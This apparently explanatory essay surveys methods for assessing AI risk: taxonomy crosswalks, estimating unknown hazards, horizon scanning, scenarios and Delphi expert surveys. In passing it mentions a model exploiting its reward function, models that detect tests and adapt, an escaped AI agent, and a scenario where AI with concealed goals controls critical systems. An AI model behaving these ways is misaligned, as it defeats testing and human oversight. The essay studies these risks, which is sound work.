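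Coggins and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's framework gives low priority to evaluating 21 of MIT's 24 categories. The framework's scope does seem narrow, but the exact number depends on some debatable links. For example, MIT's definition of governance failure concerns regulation and oversight that can't keep pace with AI. The OpenAI passage linked to it is about whether a model could speed up AI development so much that existing oversight becomes insufficient. These overlap at best, and without this link the count would be 22.

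Other links give OpenAI more credit than a strict reading would. The subdomain on weapons counts as one that OpenAI evaluates, although the framework doesn't call for evaluating autonomous weapons or powerful explosives, and calls only for research on nuclear and radiological weapons. Coggins and colleagues explain these partial matches in notes, but a reader who sees only "21 of 24" won't know that some matches are partial.

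The number is also a poor guide to what OpenAI does as a company. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for hallucinations, bias and other problems outside the framework.

Coggins and colleagues and Hung and colleagues both use the MIT taxonomy, but subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in one of their tables and fraud in the other. Anyone who merged the two datasets by number would confuse these risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues try to prevent such errors by giving each category a permanent identifier and redirecting retired identifiers to their replacements.

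### One common taxonomy or several linked ones

The best argument for a common taxonomy is that it makes comparison much easier. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website that uses the MIT domains to show published risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. Researchers can use the site to look for risks that academics discuss a lot but that rarely appear in incident records. A common taxonomy also saves work, because linking each of the 74 documents in the MIT repository to it would take 74 crosswalks, while linking every pair of documents would take 2,701.

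With this saving, however, any comparison between two of those documents depends on two links, one from each document to the common taxonomy. If both links are approximate, the comparison may be false.

A common taxonomy would also have to choose one way of dividing risks, and people divide them differently for good reasons. The World Internet Conference notes that the EU AI Act sorts applications by level of risk, that China's AI Safety Governance Framework separates risks within the technology from those that arise in its use, and that some developers sort by capability. A regulator who had to replace the Act's levels with the MIT domains would lose the basis for deciding which obligations apply. The conference favours mappings between frameworks and a shared vocabulary.

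Several linked taxonomies therefore seem better for most purposes, with a common one as an index for searching and rough counts. A company checking whether it complies with a law should use a direct link to that law and read its text.

Risk categories that cover the same subject can still differ in threshold or legal force. A cyberattack that costs a hospital $10 million belongs in the MIT subdomain on cyberattacks but falls far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The NIST profile is voluntary, whereas companies must follow any provision of the AI Act that applies to them. To account for legal force, Galdon Clavell and colleagues sort the 18 frameworks they link to into three tiers: laws and standards for compliance, reference documents such as NIST's, and academic work.

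The frameworks and datasets also count different things. The MIT repository counts descriptions of risks, an incident database counts events, and AGORA counts documents. Michaels and colleagues leave it to the user to connect these. If a subdomain has 100 published risks, ten incidents and three laws, a crosswalk can show these numbers side by side, but it can't show whether three laws are enough.

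## Unknown unknowns and how complete a list of hazards can be

Crosswalks can link lists of risks, but they can't reveal a hazard that is on none of the lists. An *unknown unknown* is a hazard that the people assessing a system neither know about nor understand. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the phrase famous at a news briefing in February 2002, and safety engineers have since adopted it. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), for example, opens with his words.

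### Awareness and understanding

The term "unknown unknowns" belongs to a matrix that sorts risks by assessors' awareness and understanding of them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) uses the matrix to choose assessment methods. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) uses it to classify 210 safety benchmarks, and the last column gives the counts.

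| Cell | Aware? | Understood? | AI example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Yes | Yes | A model exploits a flaw in its reward function in a way that testers can reproduce | 170 |
| Known unknown | Yes | No | A larger model will probably gain new abilities, but nobody can say which | 33 |
| Unknown known | No | Yes | A developer's tests miss a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data, which other researchers have documented | 5 |
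| Unknown unknown | No | No | AI agents copy one another's decisions, before anyone has tested many agents together | 2 |

The last example works only in hindsight, because nobody can name their own current unknown unknowns. Researchers have since seen this herding in tests with several agents, so it is no longer an unknown unknown for them.

An "unknown known" is knowledge that exists but hasn't reached the assessors. Which category a hazard belongs to depends on who is assessing it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gives the example of the 1987 stock market crash, which was a known unknown to a few people and an unknown unknown to almost everyone else. Similarly, a company may be surprised that users become dependent on its companion chatbot, even though teenagers have discussed this dependence on Reddit for months.

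Yu and colleagues warn that the emphasis on known knowns can create unwarranted confidence. Some imbalance is unavoidable, because the makers of a fixed test must decide in advance what counts as failing. The small number of benchmarks for unknown knowns is harder to justify, because someone has already researched those risks.

### Knight's distinction

The economist Frank Knight made a different distinction in 1921. In his terms, people face *risk* when they can put probabilities on the outcomes, as an insurer can with house fires, and *uncertainty* when they can't.

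Uncertainty in Knight's sense often concerns well-known hazards. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that we may know that AI can help with some cyber tasks without being able to estimate how much it will increase cyberattacks. This is a known unknown in the matrix.

Conversely, it is possible to have a usable probability for hazards that nobody can yet describe. A software company might know from experience that one release in five brings a kind of bug it has never seen. The two problems have different remedies. Better data on attacks would reduce the uncertainty about cybercrime, but only a wider search would turn up a hazard that nobody has thought of.

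### Can anyone search for an unknown unknown?

One view is that nobody can search for unknown unknowns, because you have to be able to describe what you're searching for. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) comes close to this view, arguing that evaluators can't test for capabilities they haven't thought of, and that AI systems may have abilities very unlike those of humans. For instance, a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that human experts miss.

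I think this view is mistaken, because people searching for hazards only need to recognise them when they appear, not describe them beforehand. In *fuzzing*, for example, a program feeds software large numbers of altered inputs, and the tester can find a bug without having predicted it, as long as they notice the crash.

Involving people with different backgrounds helps uncover hazards, because one group's unknown unknown may be common knowledge in another. For example, a nurse and a burglar would look for different problems in a home robot.

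Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that assessors reason backwards from harms as well as forwards from a system's properties. A team that starts from "a 14-year-old has stopped sleeping" may identify dependence as a hazard even if no one had thought of it beforehand. This works because kinds of harm seem to change more slowly than technology. For example, the generative AI incidents that Li, Bickersteth and colleagues coded mostly fitted existing categories of harm.

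Monitoring can pick up anomalies, such as a sudden rise in conversations that last three hours, before anybody has an explanation for them.

People can find many unknown unknowns, but probably not those whose effects nobody would recognise as harm. For example, if a chatbot slowly made its users worse at handling disagreement, a tester could read every conversation and see nothing wrong.

Not every developer has committed to searching for unknown hazards. Stelling and colleagues checked companies' safety frameworks for open-ended red teaming, both internal and external, with a stated method, resources and expertise. They also wanted it to cover changes within familiar domains, such as a model becoming more capable of something dangerous because it can take in longer texts. One framework scored 0% because it mentioned no such procedure, internal or external.

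### Why a long list looks complete

People who have a list tend to overestimate how complete it is. *Fault trees*, a 1978 psychology study, used diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, and found that people were "quite insensitive" to what the diagrams left out.

If a diagram of why a car won't start omits the battery, people should add the probability of a dead battery to the branch labelled "all other problems". *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) reports that they add only part of it. An "other" row in a risk register is therefore a weak safeguard against omitted hazards.

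The 1978 study also found that a branch seemed more important when researchers split it in two. If the same is true of risk taxonomies, the 72 categories for privacy violations in AIR 2024 may make privacy look more important than it is, without helping readers notice missing risks.

Authors can at least state what they left out, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks include such a statement. Ziosi and colleagues set a better example by saying that their list of open problems is not exhaustive, and that an area may have few entries because people understand it too poorly to describe its problems.

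### Estimating how many hazards are missing

Because people judge gaps badly, a numerical estimate would help. Biologists have long worked on such estimates. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip might find, as Eriksson (2026) recounts in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*.

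The usual methods for estimating how many species a search missed rely on the species it found only once or twice. Common species carry almost no information about the missing ones, because any search would find them. But if many species turned up only once, the search has probably missed others by chance. These methods also work outside biology. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how statisticians estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but never used, given that 14,376 of the 31,534 different words in his works appear only once.

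In an invented example, a company receives 100 reports about its chatbot, describing 40 distinct hazards in total. Twenty hazards appear in one report each, eight appear in two each, and the other 12 account for the remaining 64 reports.

The *Good–Turing* estimate gives the chance that the next report will describe a new hazard. It divides the number of hazards seen once by the number of reports:

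20 / 100 = 20%

Of the 100 reports, 20 describe a hazard that none of the other 99 mentions. Each of those hazards would have been new to someone who had read only the other 99.

The *Chao estimator* gives the number of hazards that nobody has reported. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, show how to derive it from a simple model in which every hazard turns up at random, at the same average rate:

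1. In this model, the number of hazards seen twice divided by the number seen once is about half the average number of reports per hazard. Here 8/20 is 0.4, so the average is 0.8.
2. The number seen once divided by the number never seen is about equal to that average. So the number never seen is 20/0.8, or 25.

In a single formula, this is the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice:

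20² / (2 × 8) = 25

The company's list of 40 hazards is therefore missing at least 25 others. The figure is a minimum because real hazards differ in how often they turn up, and the missing ones tend to be the rarest. Schmitz and Rahmann found that simple methods of this kind often underestimate when the sample is small and the population is mixed.

The two estimates are easy to confuse. In this example, 25 of the 65 hazards (38%) are missing, but they would account for only about 20% of future reports. Neither figure measures how serious the missing hazards are.

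In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapted the Good–Turing approach for developers deciding when to stop testing. A developer who recalculates the probability of unknown unknowns after every test and stops at the first low estimate may just have had a lucky run of tests. Their method gives an upper limit on this probability that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

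The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, after a language model had identified the failures and software had grouped them into 538 categories. Over 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure fell only from about 15% to just under 10%.

### Why the assumptions often fail for AI

These estimates assume that the reports are independent. Eriksson describes divers who count tropical fish and may report the same fish several times. AI testers can likewise report the same problem several times if they read about it online and then all try it.

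In the invented example, suppose that a news story prompts one more report each of ten hazards that had been seen only once. There are now 110 reports, with ten hazards seen once and 18 seen twice. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new hazard falls from 20% to 9%, and the estimated number of missing hazards falls from 25 to about three. The list now looks almost complete, even though no new hazards have been added to it.

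The estimates also depend on how fine the categories are. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied data from wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking. When they divided 14 activities into 44 and then 78 more specific situations, the estimated share of use that fell in situations with too little data rose, although the data had not changed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which analyses the criteria that language models can put into words, reports that almost every item counted as new when the categories were very fine.

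This probably explains some of the slow progress with the coding agents. At a failure rate of 15%, roughly 750 sessions failed, so the 538 categories averaged fewer than two failed sessions each. Li, Hays and colleagues suggest a more practical definition, which counts a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not have prevented it.

The system also has to stay the same. A model update, a new tool or a new use can create hazards that no earlier report could have described. Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for a difference between test tasks and real ones, but only if the developer knows how large it is. Wisakanto and colleagues add that some models can detect tests and adapt to them, in which case more testing of the same kind won't help much.

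A hazard that nobody reports can't affect the figures. For example, teenagers who feel ashamed of their dependence may not contact the company. Sampling also can't rule out a catastrophe so unlikely that it would almost never appear in a test.

For these reasons, a low estimate is poor evidence that a list is complete. A high estimate is more useful if the categories are sensible, because the company can learn from it that the search is far from finished.

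### Protection without a name for the hazard

Some precautions work even if the list is incomplete. Engineers design bridges to carry far more than the expected load, which also protects against poor steel and some errors in their own calculations. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an "ample buffer" in risk estimates for the same reason. A developer could, for example, add safeguards well before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. But a margin protects only against the kind of stress that somebody thought to measure, so a bridge that can carry three times its expected load may still collapse from vibrating in the wind.

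Staged release limits how many people an unforeseen hazard can hurt. If a developer starts with 1,000 users, a harm that affects one user in 100 will almost certainly occur in that group, but one that affects one in 100,000 has only a 1% chance of occurring there. A two-week trial would also miss dependence on the system that takes six months to develop.

Societies can prepare too. On 4 December 2026, Régis and colleagues presented a guide for policymakers on the OECD's AI policy site. Three researchers wrote the guide with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. It proposes that governments not only predict probabilities and impacts but also strengthen *resilience* by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the capacity to adapt. A hospital with offline backups, for instance, can recover from a cyberattack whether a criminal or an escaped AI agent caused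 it.

The idea has some political support. In September, the British minister for AI urged other countries to build defenses (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a society's vulnerability and its capacity to cope and adapt, which can be used to check whether a country is prepared.

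Critics can object that resilience gives developers an excuse not to look for hazards. A company might argue that if surprises are inevitable, society should strengthen hospitals and schools rather than pay for another round of testing. The company would save money, while the public would pay for the defences and suffer any harm they failed to prevent. Resilience also does little against irreversible harm, such as death, and it still requires some idea of what to protect, since offline backups, for example, don't help a lonely teenager.

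This objection is much stronger against developers than against governments. Régis and colleagues write for policymakers, who know less about AI systems than the companies do and may have to act before the evidence is conclusive. A developer can test its own model and read its users' complaints. A developer that wants to rely on society's resilience to handle the remaining hazards should first show how it searched for them.

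## Horizon scanning and scenarios

Resilience limits the damage from hazards that nobody foresaw. *Foresight*, the structured exploration of possible futures, is an attempt to foresee more of them.

### Signs, futures and probabilities

*Horizon scanning* is a systematic search for early signs of change that may bring new risks. A *weak signal* is a sign so faint or ambiguous that its importance is still unclear. A *scenario* is a coherent account of one plausible future. A *forecast* is an estimate of how likely a specific event is to happen by a given date. The examples in the table are invented.

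| Method | What it produces | Example for companion chatbots | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | A list of signs | Teenagers post that they grieved when an update changed their companion's personality | The important sign is missing, or lost among trivial ones |
| Scenario planning | A set of possible futures | By 2030 most teenagers have a companion, and two companies supply nearly all of them | The futures are so alike that any plan works in all of them |
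| Forecasting | A probability | A 30% chance that a given country bans companions for under-16s by the end of 2028 | Events given a 30% chance happen far more or less often than that |

*Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2019) treats scanning as only the intelligence-gathering part of foresight, because someone still has to interpret the signs. For example, the posts about grief could be a sign of dependence, of a badly explained update, or of nothing important.

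### The OECD's method, applied to companion chatbots

Polchar (2024), in *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, proposes a method for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It is meant for uncertain, evolving threats that cross borders, and it has four main steps:

1. Scan for weak signals, including in unconventional sources such as patents and crowd forecasts.
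2. Draw *futures wheels*, which trace the consequences of a development outwards.
3. Carry out a *cross-impact analysis*, which examines how developments affect one another.
4. Build several scenario worlds, or "Risk-Worlds", and explore how the risk would appear in each.

Suppose a scan has turned up the posts about grief. A team writes "many teenagers have an AI companion" in the middle of a sheet of paper and asks what would happen next. It then asks the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds.

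| First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers can talk to a companion at any hour | Fewer of them go to a school counsellor when upset | Schools cut counselling, so there is less help when a chatbot mishandles a crisis |
| Companies store intimate confidences | A breach exposes them | Teenagers stop trusting all online mental health services, including good ones |
| Users become attached to one particular companion | The company closes, and all its users lose their companions on the same day | Crisis lines receive more calls than they can answer |

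The last row is the most useful to the company because its risk register covers teenagers who can't stop using the chatbot, but not teenagers whose chatbot disappears. The company could add this risk now and plan for a gradual shutdown.

A futures wheel is a good way to find risks but a poor way to rank them, because every step in it is a guess. If each of three steps in a row had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a one-in-eight chance of happening.

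A wheel also only branches outwards, so a team can easily miss how one branch affects another. In a cross-impact analysis, the team lists developments along both sides of a grid and records in each cell whether one would make the other more or less likely. For example, the team might list widespread dependence on companions, a ban on companions for under-16s, and the collapse of a large companion company. Dependence makes a ban more likely, because parents will demand one. A ban makes a collapse more likely, because the company loses customers. The collapse would then take companions away from dependent adults, whom the ban was never meant to affect. A regulator who considered the three developments separately would probably miss this effect.

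The scenario worlds test whether a remedy works in more than one future. If a few companies run all AI companions on their own servers, a regulator can require them to give notice before a shutdown. If people run companions on their own computers, no company can take them away, but no company can add a crisis message either. Polchar recommends understanding risks "at source", which includes looking for vulnerabilities. One vulnerability in both worlds is that a teenager may have nobody else to talk to, and a school counsellor would help in both.

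### How organisations scan

The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025. Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, contributed a collection of 64 openly available scans, which it describes in *Scan of scans*. The exercises ranged from the work of small government units to international initiatives, and some teams now use AI to analyse their material. The OECD found that organisations have trouble interpreting early signals, and it calls for robust standards and more international collaboration so that scans inform policy.

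The review covers technology in general, and the OECD highlights fields such as advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering. This limits its usefulness for identifying AI hazards. For example, a technology scan could list companion chatbots as a growing market without mentioning how they might harm teenagers.

### The UK's AI scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five scenarios that government departments can test their policies against. The office built them from six *critical uncertainties*, meaning factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict:

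- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and at which tasks it matches or exceeds humans.
- **Distribution and model access:** who develops the best systems and who can use them.
- **Security:** whether AI remains controllable, and how well malicious people exploit it.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mostly replaces workers or helps them.
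- **Global cooperation:** whether countries work together on AI or compete.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Adoption is limited, few people lose their jobs, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Same | Downloadable models nearly match the best closed ones, and malicious use is widespread |
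| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | Humans stay involved in most work, the economy booms, and allies share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | Same | Many office workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race and neglect safety, and AI systems with concealed goals control critical systems |

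The office had produced an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Removing the implausible or self-contradictory ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Five scenarios can only sample these possibilities, even though many of the combinations would be nearly identical or make no sense.

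The office published the 2023 set in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later because AI had changed so much. In March 2024, leading models succeeded around 50% of the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. By February 2026, they had the same success rate on tasks that take a person 12 hours. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and US policy had shifted from safety towards growth.

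The uncertainties hardly changed. The office renamed some and, after feedback from reviewers, separated labour displacement from adoption, because AI can be widely used without replacing many workers. But the range of plausible answers had gone out of date. In the new edition, even the lowest capability score represents systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

The office acknowledges that the scenarios cover little of people's private lives, and suggests that policymakers work out effects such as loneliness for themselves. In Slow Burn, many young people depend on AI companions, and many start-ups collapse in a market correction in 2028. The office doesn't connect the two, but an official who did would identify the same shutdown risk that appears in the futures wheel.

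### Foresight with simulated participants

People who brainstorm about risks tend to focus on familiar ones. Two experiments tested whether language models can help. Edyta Bogucka and Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs worked on both, so the results are not independent.

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia et al., 2026) examines four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. Six AI agents, with attitudes ranging from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", filled in a futures wheel for each use, and the researchers repeated this 30 times. An average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the use. Removing benefits and duplicates left 27 to 47 risks.

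For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in wheels on their own, some with AI help. The risks were then rated by 290 experts who didn't know their source. They judged 93% of a selection of the agents' risks to be systemic. The share was between 24% and 63% for people working with AI help. It was mostly between 12% and 50% for people working without it, though all seven risks that experts in this group listed for the assisted-dying app were rated systemic.

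This evidence for the agents is weaker than it looks. The researchers had told the agents to finish with consequences for society and given them a definition, and the agents' answers are full of words like "globally" and "widespread". The raters considered the risks identified by humans more likely and more severe. They found the agents' risks more novel, but average novelty was below 3 on a five-point scale for every use.

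Seven senior specialists also reviewed the risks the agents had identified for the three less mature uses and added 19 of their own. One asked whether a school or the police would find out if a child told the toy about abuse. Others pointed to electronic waste, whereas the agents had identified no environmental risks.

The agents' lists of distinct risks and benefits stopped growing after about 20 runs. A species estimate would suggest only that the lists included nearly everything this model would produce under these instructions. Fröhling and colleagues say that language models rearrange what people have already anticipated, and so don't supply true unknown unknowns.

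In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tested whether ideas from a network of simulated stakeholders, such as a parent and a pharmacist, help people think of more risks. They divided 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams. Before drawing a wheel for a companion chatbot, five teams read a list of risks from workshops with AI practitioners, and the other six read an equally long list from the simulated stakeholders.

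| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Simulated list |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second order | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third order | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the simulated list found more risks in most categories, including 5.6 socioeconomic and environmental risks compared with 2.4. The other teams found slightly more privacy risks. With so few teams, one or two talkative ones could explain much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues measured the number and kinds of risks the teams found, but not whether the risks were plausible.

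The researchers' evidence that the simulated risks are novel has a different problem. They rated only risks that matched something the practitioners had already listed, which excluded any idea the practitioners hadn't thought of. The simulated parent got the top novelty score for suggesting that users might rely too much on the chatbot, a harm the researchers acknowledge was already in the literature.

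Practitioners seem to hold a similar view of AI's usefulness. The World Economic Forum's *AI in strategic foresight* reports how 167 foresight experts in 55 countries used AI. They valued it mainly for saving time, and many doubted the quality of its output.

### Does foresight work?

Anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known. The *Brier score*, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A good average over many forecasts is evidence of skill. Forecasts about the most advanced AI are hard to score this way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against.

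Scenarios are harder to score. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its five scenarios and expects the real future to contain elements of all of them, so almost no outcome could prove them wrong. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does not intervene, so one that doesn't come true may still have been useful. Ministers might, for example, read the Transformation Economy scenario and prevent the job losses it describes.

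A better test of foresight is whether it improves people's decisions. Researchers could give scenarios to a random half of a group of policy teams and later compare how well each half's plans held up. None of the evidence above comes from such a comparison. The office reports that departments use its scenarios widely, which shows demand but not better policy. Health agencies have scanned for new treatments for many years, but *How can health systems prepare for new and emerging health technologies?* reports that evidence of the impact is limited.

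Low-effort methods are still reasonable to use. A futures wheel takes a few people an afternoon, and the shutdown risk only has to be plausible to be listed in the register. A large scanning unit is much harder to justify on the current evidence.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The *Collingridge dilemma* is that a technology is easiest to change early on, when people know least about its effects. For example, a company can easily remove long-term memory from an AI companion before launch. Once a million users are attached to companions that remember them, removing that memory would itself cause harm.

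The dilemma also makes foresight hard to test. In Fröhling and colleagues' experiment, the risks that the agents produced for the companion chatbot, which is already in wide use, were mostly ones that researchers had already documented. The agents' less familiar risks concerned the griefbot and the assisted-dying app, and nobody can yet check whether those predictions are right. Even the specialists disagreed about how many of the app's risks were systemic. One put the share at 58% and another at 92%.

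Companies can avoid part of the dilemma by making early choices easy to reverse. For example, a company could launch its companion without long-term memory and add it after studying users for a year, since adding memory later hurts far fewer people than removing it.

### Signals that nobody acts on

Organisations can also notice a signal and do nothing. *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* (2012) pointed out that conservationists had ways to spot emerging issues but no process for choosing a response. In a trial of such a process, 12 organisations each assessed 15 issues. Governments have a similar gap. The OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* found that few of the countries it studied hold exercises for emerging risks, and that Korea, which does hold them, could link these exercises better to its foresight work.

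Doing nothing is often a sensible response to a single signal. Scanners usually filter and prioritise signals before assessing them, as *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* describes. Suppose five of 100 signals matter, and the filter keeps four of them, along with 19 of the other 95. A manager who acted on all 23 remaining signals would be responding to 19 false alarms. After a few of these, the manager may start to ignore the scanners altogether.

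Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on observable triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. The companion company could set similar triggers based on its signs of dependence. If more than, say, 5% of the teenagers who delete their accounts come back within a week, a named manager would have to review the chatbot's memory and personality features within a month. The 5% is somewhat arbitrary, but agreeing on it beforehand makes it harder for the manager to keep waiting for better evidence.

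## Delphi studies and other surveys of experts

A manager who can't act on every signal has to decide which ones matter most, usually without much data. One option is to ask experts. In a *Delphi study*, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and may revise their own after seeing the other experts' answers.

### How the rounds work

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual procedure. Suppose that ten experts have to estimate what share of a companion chatbot's teenage users will try to stop within a year and fail:

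1. Each expert reads the same briefing and independently gives an estimate with written reasons. The estimates range from 2% to 40%.
2. A facilitator circulates the estimates and reasons without names. It emerges that the expert who said 40% counted everyone who had ever reinstalled the app.
3. The experts revise their estimates. Most now say between 5% and 12%, but one stays at 25%, arguing that teenagers hide failed attempts. The facilitator may run more rounds until the answers settle.

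Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous professor or with the majority, and their written reasons show which disagreements are really about definitions. A careful facilitator also reports a dissenting view and the argument for it, because the dissenter may be right.

The Delphi method can't correct an assumption that the whole panel shares. If all ten experts assume that parents know about the account, more rounds will only make them more confident. The results therefore depend heavily on whom the organisers invite. Experts may also move towards the average simply because it is the average, which narrows the range of answers without anyone having learned anything.

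Delphi studies are slow and expensive. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. One assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

### The study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied the Delphi method to the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of one another's ratings, along with anonymous comments and AI-written summaries. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

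To qualify, experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how much harm the risk would cause by September 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which are shown here:

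| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
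| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

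| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

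Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The order of the top five means little, since their average severities differ by only 0.05 points and their intervals overlap. The count of 18 is also uncertain. The interval for false information includes values below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move a risk across that threshold.

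The effect of mitigation is hard to interpret because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) instead asked 76 experts about 27 specific measures. Depending on the kind of risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. But the experts were told to make two strong assumptions, that the law required each measure and that developers carried it out well.

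### What "21.5%" means

The 21.5% is an average of what experts believe. It isn't an observed frequency, because there are no data on catastrophes across many five-year periods with advanced AI. The confidence interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and it would be just as narrow if they were all wrong in the same way.

An average can also hide disagreement among experts. If eight experts say 5% and two say 60%, the average is 16%, which isn't close to anyone's estimate. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

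International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. Two figures in the study are close to one in five: the average probability of catastrophic harm, and the 21.6% of experts who chose dangerous capabilities as one of their top three concerns. Neither is the share of experts who think AI could develop such capabilities.

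MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the 24 probabilities because the categories overlap, so a single catastrophe could count under several of them. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't apply to overlapping categories.

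### Problems with the scale

The most serious problem is that "catastrophic" includes both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, which equates each death with a loss of $100,000. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of AI risks, introduced in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths would correspond to $2.2 trillion, 22 times the Delphi study's financial threshold.

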